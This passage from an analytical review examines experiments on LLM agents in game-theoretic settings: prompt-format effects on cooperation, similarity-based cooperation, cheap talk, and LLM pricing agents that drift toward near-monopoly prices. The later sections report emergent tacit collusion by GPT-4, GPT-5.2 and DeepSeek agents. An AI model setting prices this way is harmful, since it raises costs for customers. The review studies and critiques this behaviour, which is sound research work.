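GPT-5.2's result with the prose prompt is also odd, so it is not a clear baseline for measuring the effect of the bullets. The model was told that there were ten rounds and that it had to maximise its payoff, so it should have defected at least in the last round. But it cooperated in 98.2% of all choices, which means that it defected in at most 18% of last-round choices. GPT-5.2 may have cooperated on the assumption that its copy would make the same choice, since it was told that the other player was a model with the same kind of prompt; if not, it did not follow its persona.

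If the software couldn't read a model's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection. A format that led to more malformed answers would therefore look less cooperative, so the rate of unreadable answers should be reported with the cooperation rates.

### How repeated play enlarges a difference

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit-for-tat. They averaged the size of the format gap over the four and compared it with the gap between two copies of the model. In percentage points, with the fixed opponents first and the copy second:

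| Formats compared | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and bullets | 27.1 → 75.2 | 31.5 → 77.7 | 7.0 → 35.7 | 10.1 → 1.3 |
| Prose and table | 58.9 → 1.2 | 42.9 → 14.3 | 7.4 → 36.0 | 5.5 → 7.7 |

An invented example helps to explain the increases. Suppose a player uses a trigger strategy, cooperating until its opponent defects and then defecting in every later round. The player also defects by accident, with a probability of 2% per round under one format and 10% under another. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it cooperates in 98% of rounds under the first format and 90% under the second, a gap of 8 points. If two such players meet, however, one accident soon leads both to defect for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds, they cooperate about 84% of the time under the first format and 45% under the second. The gap grows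 to 39 points, although the format's direct effect is the same.

In the May experiment by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.2 played against an opponent who always cooperates. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose persona. This is the largest difference possible, because defecting against this opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected practically every time with the table persona and practically never with the prose persona. With the bulleted persona, it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table persona, which implies that it defected in about 27% of rounds. With the same bulleted persona, it defected in 77% of rounds against its own copy.

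Repeated play can also hide a difference, as the row for prose and table shows. With the table persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy but exploited an opponent that never retaliated, which is sensible for a player who wants points. An experimenter who watched only the games between copies would have concluded that prose and table were interchangeable.

Retaliation is probably not the whole explanation, because the prompts differ too. The prompt describes a fixed-strategy opponent as following an unknown external policy, but it describes the model's copy as another model with the same prompt framing, which may itself make cooperation more attractive. First-round choices would help here, as they did in the payoff-scaling experiment, because they come before any retaliation.

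### Moralised instructions and the display of history

Ye and colleagues varied the game's instructions while keeping the prose persona fixed. A moralised version asks the player to "cooperate fairly" or to "exploit" the other person for personal gain. It raised cooperation among copies of GPT-5.2 by 19.3 points over the standard wording. It raised DeepSeek's by 2.2 points, and the changes for Claude (+0.8) and Gemini (−9.0) could be due to chance. The May paper's summary that moralised wording increases cooperation therefore applies mostly to GPT-5.2.

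An increase of 19.3 points means that GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard instructions, since cooperation can't exceed 100%. With the same prose persona in the format experiment, it cooperated 98.2% of the time, probably because the two standard prompts differ. One repeats that the goal is to maximise total points, while in the other the model is only asked for "a reasonable action". If that is the reason, a difference between two neutral prompts that neither experiment was designed to test changed cooperation by at least 17 points, about as much as the moral language did.

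Another version describes cooperation as safer and defection as riskier. This is incorrect, since only a cooperator can end up with 0. DeepSeek cooperated 6.7 points less with this version than with the standard wording, and Claude cooperated 3.3 points more.

The way past rounds were displayed mattered less. Ye and colleagues showed the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest gap between any two displays was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. For Gemini it was 13.8, but the results varied too much between runs for this to be statistically significant, and I consider the size of the effect unknown.

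### Design, representation and the case for audits

Ye and colleagues divide everything an experimenter might vary into two groups. Design-level perturbations change part of the simulated system, such as the model, the network that connects the players or the rules of interaction. Representation-level perturbations change only how the prompt presents the system. They put persona content in the first group and persona format in the second.

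The split resembles the one between environment changes and payoff-preserving changes, and has the same difficult cases. For example, the researchers list replacing "Left" with "Democrat" in a persona as a change of representation, but many people on the left aren't Democrats.

They also apply the split to a second simulation, in which 100 model-driven users of a social network discuss AI regulation for 15 rounds. This isn't a game with payoffs, but it shows that an effect of format can be hard to see. In the October version, rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullets to prose left the type of action (post, repost, reply or stay silent) unchanged in 99.7% of decisions. However, users reacted to people with other opinions 5 percentage points more often, and the network ended up less divided by opinion.

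The two papers disagree about which design choices matter in this simulation. In the May paper, GPT-5.2's network became more divided when users saw ten posts instead of five, and the share of users active in each round made no significant difference. In the October paper, the share of active users made a significant difference and the number of posts did not. The statistical tests changed between the papers, but so did the estimates. The effect of the number of posts on the main measure of division fell from 0.030 to 0.001, which suggests that robustness audits need replication as much as the findings they check.

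In the May paper, Ye and colleagues answer several objections. The most basic is that every empirical method is sensitive to design. Estimates from random sampling depend on the starting seed, traditional simulations on their initial conditions, and studies of people on who takes part and how the researchers measure things. Ye and colleagues agree, but they point out that other fields have developed routines for handling this, such as testing a model on data it hasn't seen or rerunning an analysis under every reasonable specification. Simulations with LLMs need their own routine, because a prompt can vary in an enormous number of ways and nobody can tell by reading it which variations will matter.

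I find this a convincing case for audits, but it leaves open how much change is too much. The proposed routine, the Social Simulation Audit Card, at least requires researchers to set a limit before they look at the results. First they state the claim, list what they will vary and say which of those changes ought to matter. Then they decide how much change the claim can survive. Once they have the results, they report the effects and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

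By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is sensitive to implementation, because it no longer holds with a list of bullet points. The card has no verdict on the 6.2-point effect of how the history is displayed, because Ye and colleagues didn't set a tolerance in advance.

Audits cost money, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly. The researchers therefore recommend modest checks for an exploratory result, more for a claim about why something happens, and the most for advice on policy. They also recommend testing several model families before making claims about "LLM agents" in general. Someone who tested the switch from prose to bullets only on two copies of DeepSeek V3.2 would have found a gap of about 1 point and might reasonably have stopped testing.

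## Experiments that change the opponent or the rules of interaction

Some experiments change whom a model plays against, how long a partnership lasts, or whether the players can talk. These are environment changes, so each result has to be compared with the response that the incentives would justify. (A deadline is a change of the same kind, but the tests of it come from simulated military crises.)

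### Facing a player with the same name

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game with two players and 20 rounds. In each round a player receives 10 points and puts any number of them, C, into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. If T is the total that both players put in, a player earns:

payoff = (10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

Each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8. Both players earn 16 if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing. If only one contributes everything, that player earns 8 and the other earns 18. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with eleven levels of cooperation instead of two. The players know when the game ends, so if both care only about their own points and expect the same of each other, neither should contribute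 anything.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. The prompt told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced a model with its own name. It also told the model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. Each of the nine combinations of instructions ran for 100 games.

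The opponent's name doesn't change the payoffs, but it may help a player predict what the opponent will do. A selfish player who expects a copy to reciprocate could reasonably contribute more in the early rounds. For a player who prioritises collective welfare, the name should hardly matter. Each contributed point adds 0.6 to the joint total whoever the opponent is, so this player should contribute all 10. Holding points back makes sense only to discipline a free-rider, and in the first round nobody has had a chance to free-ride.

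Long and Teplica ran this experiment twice. The second time they reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning. These are the changes in the average contribution, in points, when the opponent had the model's own name. Each figure averages over the three instructions that the opponent could have:

| Model | Collective, first run | No instruction, first run | Selfish, first run | Collective, second run | No instruction, second run | Selfish, second run |
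|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Long and Teplica conclude from the first run that, except in Llama, the model's own name makes collective players contribute less and selfish players contribute more. The largest change for any combination was 4.2 points out of 10.

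The part of this conclusion about selfish players is doubtful. The paper's appendix prints the selfish prompt with the model's name but without the instruction to be selfish, although the main text includes that instruction. If the appendix shows what the models received, most of the extra generosity could come from the missing instruction. The second run's printed prompts include it, and in that run every selfish player's contribution changed by less than 1 point in every combination. In the first run, when neither player had an instruction, the name raised contributions by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

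The drop among collective players is harder to explain away. GPT-4o and Qwen3 contributed 2 to 3 points less in the first run, and the gap was there from the first round, before they could react to the opponent. This is an environment-induced bias, since the instruction gave them no reason to contribute less. But the gap was much smaller in the second run. The constant reminders may have contributed to the drop. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning sometimes mentioned them, including a "SEVENTH reminder" in one game.

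In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together under the same instruction. Each contributed point now returned only 0.4 to its contributor but still added 0.6 to the joint total. Under the collective instruction, the name made Claude Sonnet 4 contribute up to about 2.5 points more per round and Llama up to 1.5 points more. GPT-4o showed no significant effect. So the name can change contributions, but these experiments don't establish whether it generally raises or lowers them, even for a single model.

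The effect of a cover story can also depend on the kind of opponent. In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024) had OpenAI's GPT play differently framed Prisoner's Dilemmas with other machines and with people. The framing effects were strong between machines, but weaker and different in kind when machines played with people. People also play differently from machines, so some of the difference may be a response to the partner's moves.

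### The argument for cooperating with a near-copy

A shared name is only indirect evidence that two players will choose alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* instead uses a prompt that gives a percentage for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions, and tells each to maximise its own points. The game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

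Philosophers have long disputed whether this percentage should matter. Suppose the players are exact copies with the same prompt. If one cooperates, the other almost certainly does too, so the realistic outcomes are 2 points each or 1 point each. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is cooperation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called similar reasoning superrationality.

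Defenders of causal decision theory reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, because the players choose at the same moment and have no contact. Their theory counts only the effects of a choice, and defecting earns a player 1 more point whatever the copy does. Two copies who reason this way earn 1 point each, while two who reason evidentially earn 2 each. A defender of the causal view can agree that it would be better to be the sort of player who cooperates with copies, but still deny that cooperating is the better choice once the game has started.

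The dispute has mostly been hypothetical for people, but two AI agents may run the same model, which makes it much less safe to assume that they decide independently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* leaves open which theory is right, and cooperating with a near-copy isn't a bias merely because it departs from the Nash equilibrium. Researchers can still check whether a model applies either theory consistently.

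Cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. Suppose the other player makes the same choice because of the similarity with probability s, and otherwise decides independently. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating then changes the expected payoff by 2s − 1 relative to defecting, so it is the better choice when s is above 50%. If a dissimilar player does the opposite instead, the expected payoff is 2s for cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) for defecting, which raises the threshold to 75%. Most of the models that did this calculation assumed that a dissimilar player decides independently, but a few assumed that it does the opposite.

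### Where cooperation begins

The experiment covered similarity levels from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, with ten answers from each model at each level. The nine models responded as follows:

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp change to full cooperation, reached at 60–80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a rise over several levels to full cooperation, reached at 60–80% |
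| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation reached at 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Highest at 80% similarity, where it cooperates 70% of the time, then back down to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | A mixture of both actions at every level, with a slow rise |

Six of the nine models therefore behave roughly as an evidential reasoner would. In two of the published samples at exactly 50%, Kimi K2.6 calculates that cooperating and defecting are worth the same, then cooperates in one and defects in the other.

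GPT-5.4 mini follows the causal argument. When told that the similarity was 100%, it reasoned that defection is dominant and that an identical player would notice this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned the same way at 100%, but in some of its answers at 80%, it calculated an expected payoff and cooperated. Neither theory recommends cooperating with a fairly similar player and defecting against an identical one, so Haiku seems to switch between two arguments.

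The models that responded to similarity also responded sensibly to the payoffs. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points and the cost of cooperating was still 1, the evidential threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then came close to full cooperation once similarity reached 10–30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, made no qualitative difference. The large swings that Huynh and colleagues found when they rescaled prison sentences did not recur with these models and rewards.

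Rewording the signal changed how some models played. "30% different" means the same as "70% similar", so swapping them does not change the payoffs. With the "different" wording, Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini hardly reacted, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated. For these last two models, a good part of the apparent response to similarity depended on the word "similar".

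The response also did not carry over to a public goods game with three players. A player who contributed lost half a point and gave each of the others half a point. If each of the others follows with probability s, a contributor can expect to receive s points from them, so the evidential threshold is again 50%. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude never contributed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* suggests that at 50% similarity the chance of both others following is only 25%. But a contributor receives half a point from each player who follows, even if only one does, and the paper's own proof puts the threshold at 50%. By the evidential standard, which these models had seemed to apply with two players, they should have contributed above that threshold.

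### Similarity scores without information

A similarity score should matter only if it is evidence about the other player's choice. In another experiment, the prompt named the test used to compare the two players. Some tests, such as a set of decision theory problems, were clearly relevant. In two others, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each player, so a high score meant only that two random sequences matched by chance.

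The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to matching random sequences. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted these matches, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was currently unavailable.

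These may be cases of environment-induced bias, but the test with random sequences has a flaw. After describing the coins or dice, the prompt still says that the other player's "decision-making is" a given percentage similar, and explains that this refers to how the two players reason. On the evidential view, a model that believed this sentence would be right to cooperate. The prompt also asks the model to think hard about how important the test is, so a careful reader should notice the conflict. A better prompt would report only that the sequences matched, without any claim about reasoning.

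The models often overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves, which each did by reading another model's answers and explanations without seeing its own. On a set of very difficult academic questions, their answers rarely agreed. When the models were given the actual agreement rate as a similarity score, it was so low that they nearly always defected, earning 1.02 points on average. They cooperated more when given their own judgements instead, because they thought they were more alike, and earned 1.62 points on average.

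### Fixed and changing partners

Players have a clearer reason to adjust when partners change, because the reason doesn't depend on a disputed theory. A player who defects against a permanent partner risks retaliation, but that risk mostly disappears when partners change every round. Cooperation should therefore fall, at least among players who cooperate mainly to protect future payoffs.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. The models and the people all played 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got 0. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least one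 third. The prompt labeled cooperation "Blue" and defection "Yellow", and did not name the game.

People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. The models reacted quite differently:

| Player | From fixed to shuffled partners |
|---|---|
| People | 56.1% → 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% → 88% |
| Falcon 7B | Above 87% in both |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Higher with shuffled partners |
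| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% → 50.0% |

No model came close to the human drop of nearly 28 points, and two moved in the opposite direction. The models failed to adjust to the change in environment, which is a bias at least for a player who wants to maximise its own score, as the prompt instructed.

Qwen earned 300 points with shuffled partners, which is possible only if its opponents also cooperated in every round. It would have earned 400 by defecting in every round against the same choices. All five models still earned more than the human average of 157 points, because their opponents were so cooperative.

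The size of the failure is uncertain. Gao and Raffo ran each model only once per condition, and the 100 rounds of a game are not independent observations, so a few early moves could have produced Phi's rise from 28% to 50%. Besides changing the partner, the shuffled condition removed the record of the opponent's moves and used an opponent without memory. A model that had been retaliating against defections therefore lost its reason to do so, which could raise cooperation and hide a drop caused by the change of partners.

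Blue was always the cooperative action and was listed first in the prompt, and the model had to answer with a single letter, B or Y. Qwen's 200 cooperative choices may therefore reflect a bias toward answering B. In that case, it would still have failed to respond to the new situation, but its perfect cooperation rate would not be evidence of a cooperative disposition. The prompt also described the model as a human with a limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which fits poorly with the instruction to maximise its points.

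### Messages before play

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are not binding and do not affect the payoffs. Defecting is therefore still dominant in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated game or a Stag Hunt, messages can help players settle on an outcome that both prefer, though a player has reason to promise cooperation even when planning to defect.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* tests four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four games and six cover stories. In each match, two copies of a model played ten rounds without being told how many there would be. In half of the matches, each player wrote one sentence before every round, and the players saw both sentences before choosing. There were 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, cover story and messaging condition, or 19,200 pairs in all.

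The study's main outcome is the switching rate, meaning how often a player changes its action from one round to the next. These are the rates without messages and with them. In Harmony, as in the Prisoner's Delight, the cooperative action (A) is dominant:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% → 13% | 100% → 13% | 93% → 10% | 100% → 9% |
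| Granite 3.3 8B | 95% → 24% | 99% → 19% | 81% → 15% | 93% → 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% → 22% | 54% → 26% | 17% → 12% | 13% → 11% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52% → 36% | 43% → 30% | 25% → 25% | 28% → 24% |

With messages, switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five, all of which used a social or team story. Qwen and Granite account for most of the average effect.

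The switching rates without messages are more surprising than the drop. A player who chose at random, with the same odds every round, would switch at most half of the time, but Qwen and Granite alternated between A and B almost every round. They did so even in Harmony, where A earns more points than B whatever the opponent plays. Tit-for-tat doesn't explain this, because the two players often both chose A and then both chose B, while two tit-for-tat players who start with the same action never change.

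A habit of not repeating the previous letter would produce this pattern. The study didn't vary how the prompt displays past rounds, so it can't distinguish such a habit from an unstable strategy. Either way, messages seem to have helped these two models mainly by stopping this mistake.

To test whether the content of the messages mattered, the researchers took recorded games, replaced the latest message in the prompt, and used the model's probabilities of choosing A or B to calculate its expected rate of switching. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced this rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4 points, but increased it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented the filler as the partner's message. Qwen was therefore responding to both the content and its apparent source. In Falcon, filler reduced switching about as much as a real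 message (4.8 and 4.4 points). In Granite, the latest message alone had almost no effect, so the large drop over whole games probably built up through earlier messages and moves.

The effect of a message also depended on the partner's previous move. After the partner chose A, a selfish message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit did. After the partner chose B, the selfish message made Gemma 24.3 points less likely to switch. This sensitivity is reasonable, since the same sentence can mean different things after a friendly move and a hostile one.

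Messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and players earned more points. The letter itself could have contributed to this apparent increase in cooperation, because A was the mutual-benefit action in every game. A constant preference for A can't explain the result, because it would also have been present without messages and would have produced steady play instead of alternation. But a preference that determines choices once the alternation stops could explain it. Rerunning the games with B as the mutual-benefit action would show whether the messages lead these models to cooperate or only to settle on A.

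## Simulated markets and negotiations

Setting prices against a rival is much like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave this task to pairs of LLMs and found that a few lines of the instructions greatly affected the prices. They last revised the paper in August 2026, but the main runs use GPT-4 and date from December 2023 and January 2024, so how far the result extends depends on whether it holds for newer models.

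### A market with two sellers

Each firm makes its product at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers can buy from either firm or from neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. A firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all of them.

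Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what one owner of both firms would charge. Each firm earns about 22 per period if both charge 1.47 and about 34 if both charge 1.92. If one charges 1.47 and the other 1.92, the first earns about 37 and the second about 12. If the firms could choose only between these two prices, the market would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

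The threat of retaliation can keep two patient firms at the monopoly price. Against a rival charging 1.92, the most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which earns about 41 for one period. If the rival then charges 1.47 forever, the cut is worthwhile only for a firm that values next period's profit at less than about 0.4 of this period's. A price above 1.47 is bad for customers, but it isn't necessarily a mistake by the agent. Fish and colleagues call it collusion in a broad sense, meaning high prices that nobody designed the agents to produce, with or without an agreement between the firms.

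Each run lasts 300 periods. In every period, each agent receives a prompt with its goal, its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 periods of history (its own prices, sales and profits, and its rival's prices). The prompt leaves out the demand formula, the number of periods and the fact that the rival is an LLM. Because the model has no memory between calls, the prompt also includes the short plans and insights files that the model wrote in the previous period. The model then writes down its observations, updates both files and sets a price. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

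Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models to find the monopoly price as the sole seller. (Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, partly over concerns about manipulating prices.) In a similar test with one seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after each period.

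### Two instructions with the same goal

Both instructions tell the agent to put the user's long-run profit first and to explore many pricing strategies. P1 then repeats the profit goal and warns against actions that undermine profitability. P2 invites risky or aggressive experiments to gather data, mentions that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

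Each instruction was used in 21 runs, and both agents in a run received the same one. Over the last 50 periods, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. P1 agents charged substantially more, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Their profits were close to the monopoly level, but some priced above 1.92, where charging so much reduces both firms' profits. P1 therefore doesn't simply make GPT-4 better at finding the most profitable price.

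When a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, it charged more and earned less than its rival, so P1 is not the better instruction for an individual firm either.

P2 includes the fact that lower prices sell more, but P1 agents also have this information, so a lack of it doesn't explain the gap. Fish and colleagues gave fresh agents the same prompts without any market history and asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. P1 and P2 agents both answered yes in 20 out of 20 samples. P1 agents may still use the information less, since a model can state a fact when asked without using it to set a price.

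Obedience to the prompts is harder to rule out, because P1 and P2 set the same goal but give different advice on how to pursue it. An agent that tries a steep price cut is doing what P2 suggests, while under P1 the same cut may look like an action that undermines profitability.

A smaller experiment with auctions compares two prompts that differ in a single clause. Two bidders who value an item equally submit bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. One prompt says that lower bids bring higher profits after a win, and the other says that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true and obvious. Over 12 runs with each prompt, agents reminded about profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, while those reminded about winning bid nearly the full value and earned 0.6%. This is better evidence of prompt-induced bias than the gap between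 P1 and P2, because neither clause changes the goal or recommends a strategy.

Fish and colleagues also changed P2 to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. They rightly treat this as a sign that high prices are robust, but it isn't a failure to respond to incentives. A firm with only a mild preference for early profit is still well above the threshold of about 0.4, so collusion remains worthwhile.

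### Replacing an agent's plan

The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mention a price war, and an automated comparison of meanings classified 221 of these as expressing a wish to avoid one. About 60% of the 221 came from P1 agents. This is a correlation and doesn't show that the wish to avoid price wars caused the high prices.

Researchers can return a simulated market to an earlier moment, which they can't do in a laboratory experiment with people. Fish and colleagues use this in a method they call implantation. They reset a run to just before a given period, keeping the market history the same. They then replace the agent's plan with a sentence from another plan, such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war, and erase its insights. The agent chooses a price, which they compare with the price it originally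 chose in that period.

The researchers implanted three sentences about avoiding price wars, for both agents in periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, which produced 3,024 new prices. These were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. Four sentences about undercutting the competitor, implanted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038.

Erasing the insights could itself affect the price, so neither figure isolates the effect of the implanted sentence. But the researchers erased them in both experiments, and the prices moved in opposite directions. The difference of 0.077 between the two figures is therefore good evidence that the content of a plan affects the next price. The exact significance levels are less reliable, because the thousands of prices come from only 42 runs.

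Fear of price wars doesn't necessarily explain why P1 agents charge more than P2 agents. The experiment shows that inserting this worry raises prices, but not how much the worry contributes when it occurs naturally, and sentences about price wars made up less than 0.3% of the plans. The effect is also modest. P2 agents already charged 0.22 more than the competitive price, which is several times what an implanted sentence added. Small increases could still build up as each agent reacts to the other.

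The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 in P2 runs and 0.020 in P1 runs. Fish and colleagues take this as a hint that P1 agents are already disposed to avoid price wars, even when they don't write about them. The undercutting sentences lowered prices more in P1 runs (0.050) than in P2 runs (0.025). Both patterns would also appear if P1 agents started from higher prices, with less room to go up and more room to come down.

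When a rival's realised price was 1 unit lower in one period, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.10 lower and a P2 agent's about 0.02 lower. P1 agents thus seemed to punish price cuts more, as one would expect if retaliation were keeping their prices high.

### The same market with newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 condition with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so prices above the competitive level aren't peculiar to GPT-4. Average profit was 27.2 per firm, but each firm would have earned about 32 if both had steadily charged 1.79. Prices must therefore have varied a good deal between firms, periods or runs, and GPT-5.2 was less successful at sustaining a profitable high price than its average price suggests. They didn't run P2 on GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the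 wording still matters for this model.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both instructions on DeepSeek V3.1, with the same market and 21 runs each. P1 again produced clearly higher prices and profits than P2. However, only 76% of P1 runs ended above the competitive price, and P2 agents priced below it on average. The effect of the wording therefore replicated on another model, but the finding that both instructions lead to high prices did not.

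DeepSeek also reversed GPT-4's pattern of retaliation. Its P2 agents reacted more strongly to a rival's last price than its P1 agents did (0.17 against 0.08). P1 can therefore raise prices without making agents retaliate more, which weakens the case for retaliation as the general explanation for higher prices. P1 agents still wrote more about avoiding price wars, but Garra had no budget for implantation, so it is unknown whether those plans affected DeepSeek's prices.

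### Warnings, penalties and a ban on collusion

Garra then tried three ways to bring prices down. One was to add a warning to the prompt that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may lead to penalties. The simulation was otherwise unchanged and imposed no penalties.

Another experiment kept the prompt the same and changed the payoffs. The software subtracted a penalty from a firm's profit, and the penalty grew the further and longer prices stayed above the competitive level. With the penalty fully built up, two firms charging the monopoly price would keep about 17 of their 34 points per period, less than the 22 they could earn by competing. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the reason for the reduction.

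The last added a third seller that drew a random price near 1.47 each period. This lowers the competitive price for the two LLM firms to 1.39.

These are the average prices in the last 50 periods, with seven runs per cell:

| Condition | P1 | P2 | Gap | P1 runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.33 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.13 | 6 of 7 |
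| Penalty on profits | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0.04 | 0 of 7 |

The warning reduced P1 prices but didn't end high pricing. The penalty brought P1 prices close to the competitive level. The gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant in either condition, but with seven runs per cell, this is weak evidence that the gap disappeared. The reported p-value implies that the penalty results are compatible with a gap from about −0.15 to +0.30. Even the gap's fall from 0.33 to 0.08 is less than two standard errors. The penalty may well have removed the effect of the wording, but establishing that would take many more runs.

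A stronger instruction had a much larger effect in the work of Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used the same demand formula and told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Some agents were patient, meaning that the prompt told them to count next period's profit at 0.95 of this period's. Others were short-sighted and counted only the current period. In a further pairing, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. These are the average prices over five runs per condition:

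| Pair of agents | No instruction against collusion | Told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One without the rival's past prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

For two patient agents, the instruction cut the price from 2.31, well above the monopoly level, to 1.04, just above cost. At 2.31, each firm earns only about 7% more than at the competitive price, because so many customers stay away. At 1.04, each earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, and either could more than triple its profit by raising only its own price to about 1.33. The instruction stopped the high prices, but it didn't make the agents compete as the theory predicts.

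Garra's warning describes a possible consequence but leaves the profit goal in place. An agent that doesn't know what price would trigger a penalty, or how likely one is, can reasonably lower its price a little and keep some of the extra profit. The ban tested by Keppo and colleagues adds a second goal. An agent that takes the ban seriously but isn't sure what counts as collusion can play it safe by undercutting until almost no profit is left.

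The models also differ, and GPT-5-mini seems prone to extremes. Even without a ban, its short-sighted agents priced at 1.05, though an agent that cares only about current profit should charge 1.47 against an equally short-sighted rival. When a short-sighted agent met a patient one, their prices settled within 5% of each other at about 2.00, although the short-sighted agent could have earned more by cutting its price to about 1.69. In both cases, GPT-5-mini seems to have followed its rival's price instead of working out the best reply. The ban may have led patient agents to follow each other's prices down in the same way.

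The two experiments can't separate these explanations because they differ in both wording and model. Testing each model with both the warning and the ban would separate them, but this is harder because Keppo and colleagues describe the ban without printing its text. They add that firms may have no incentive to include such an instruction and that a regulator may be unable to verify it.

### Changing the sellers

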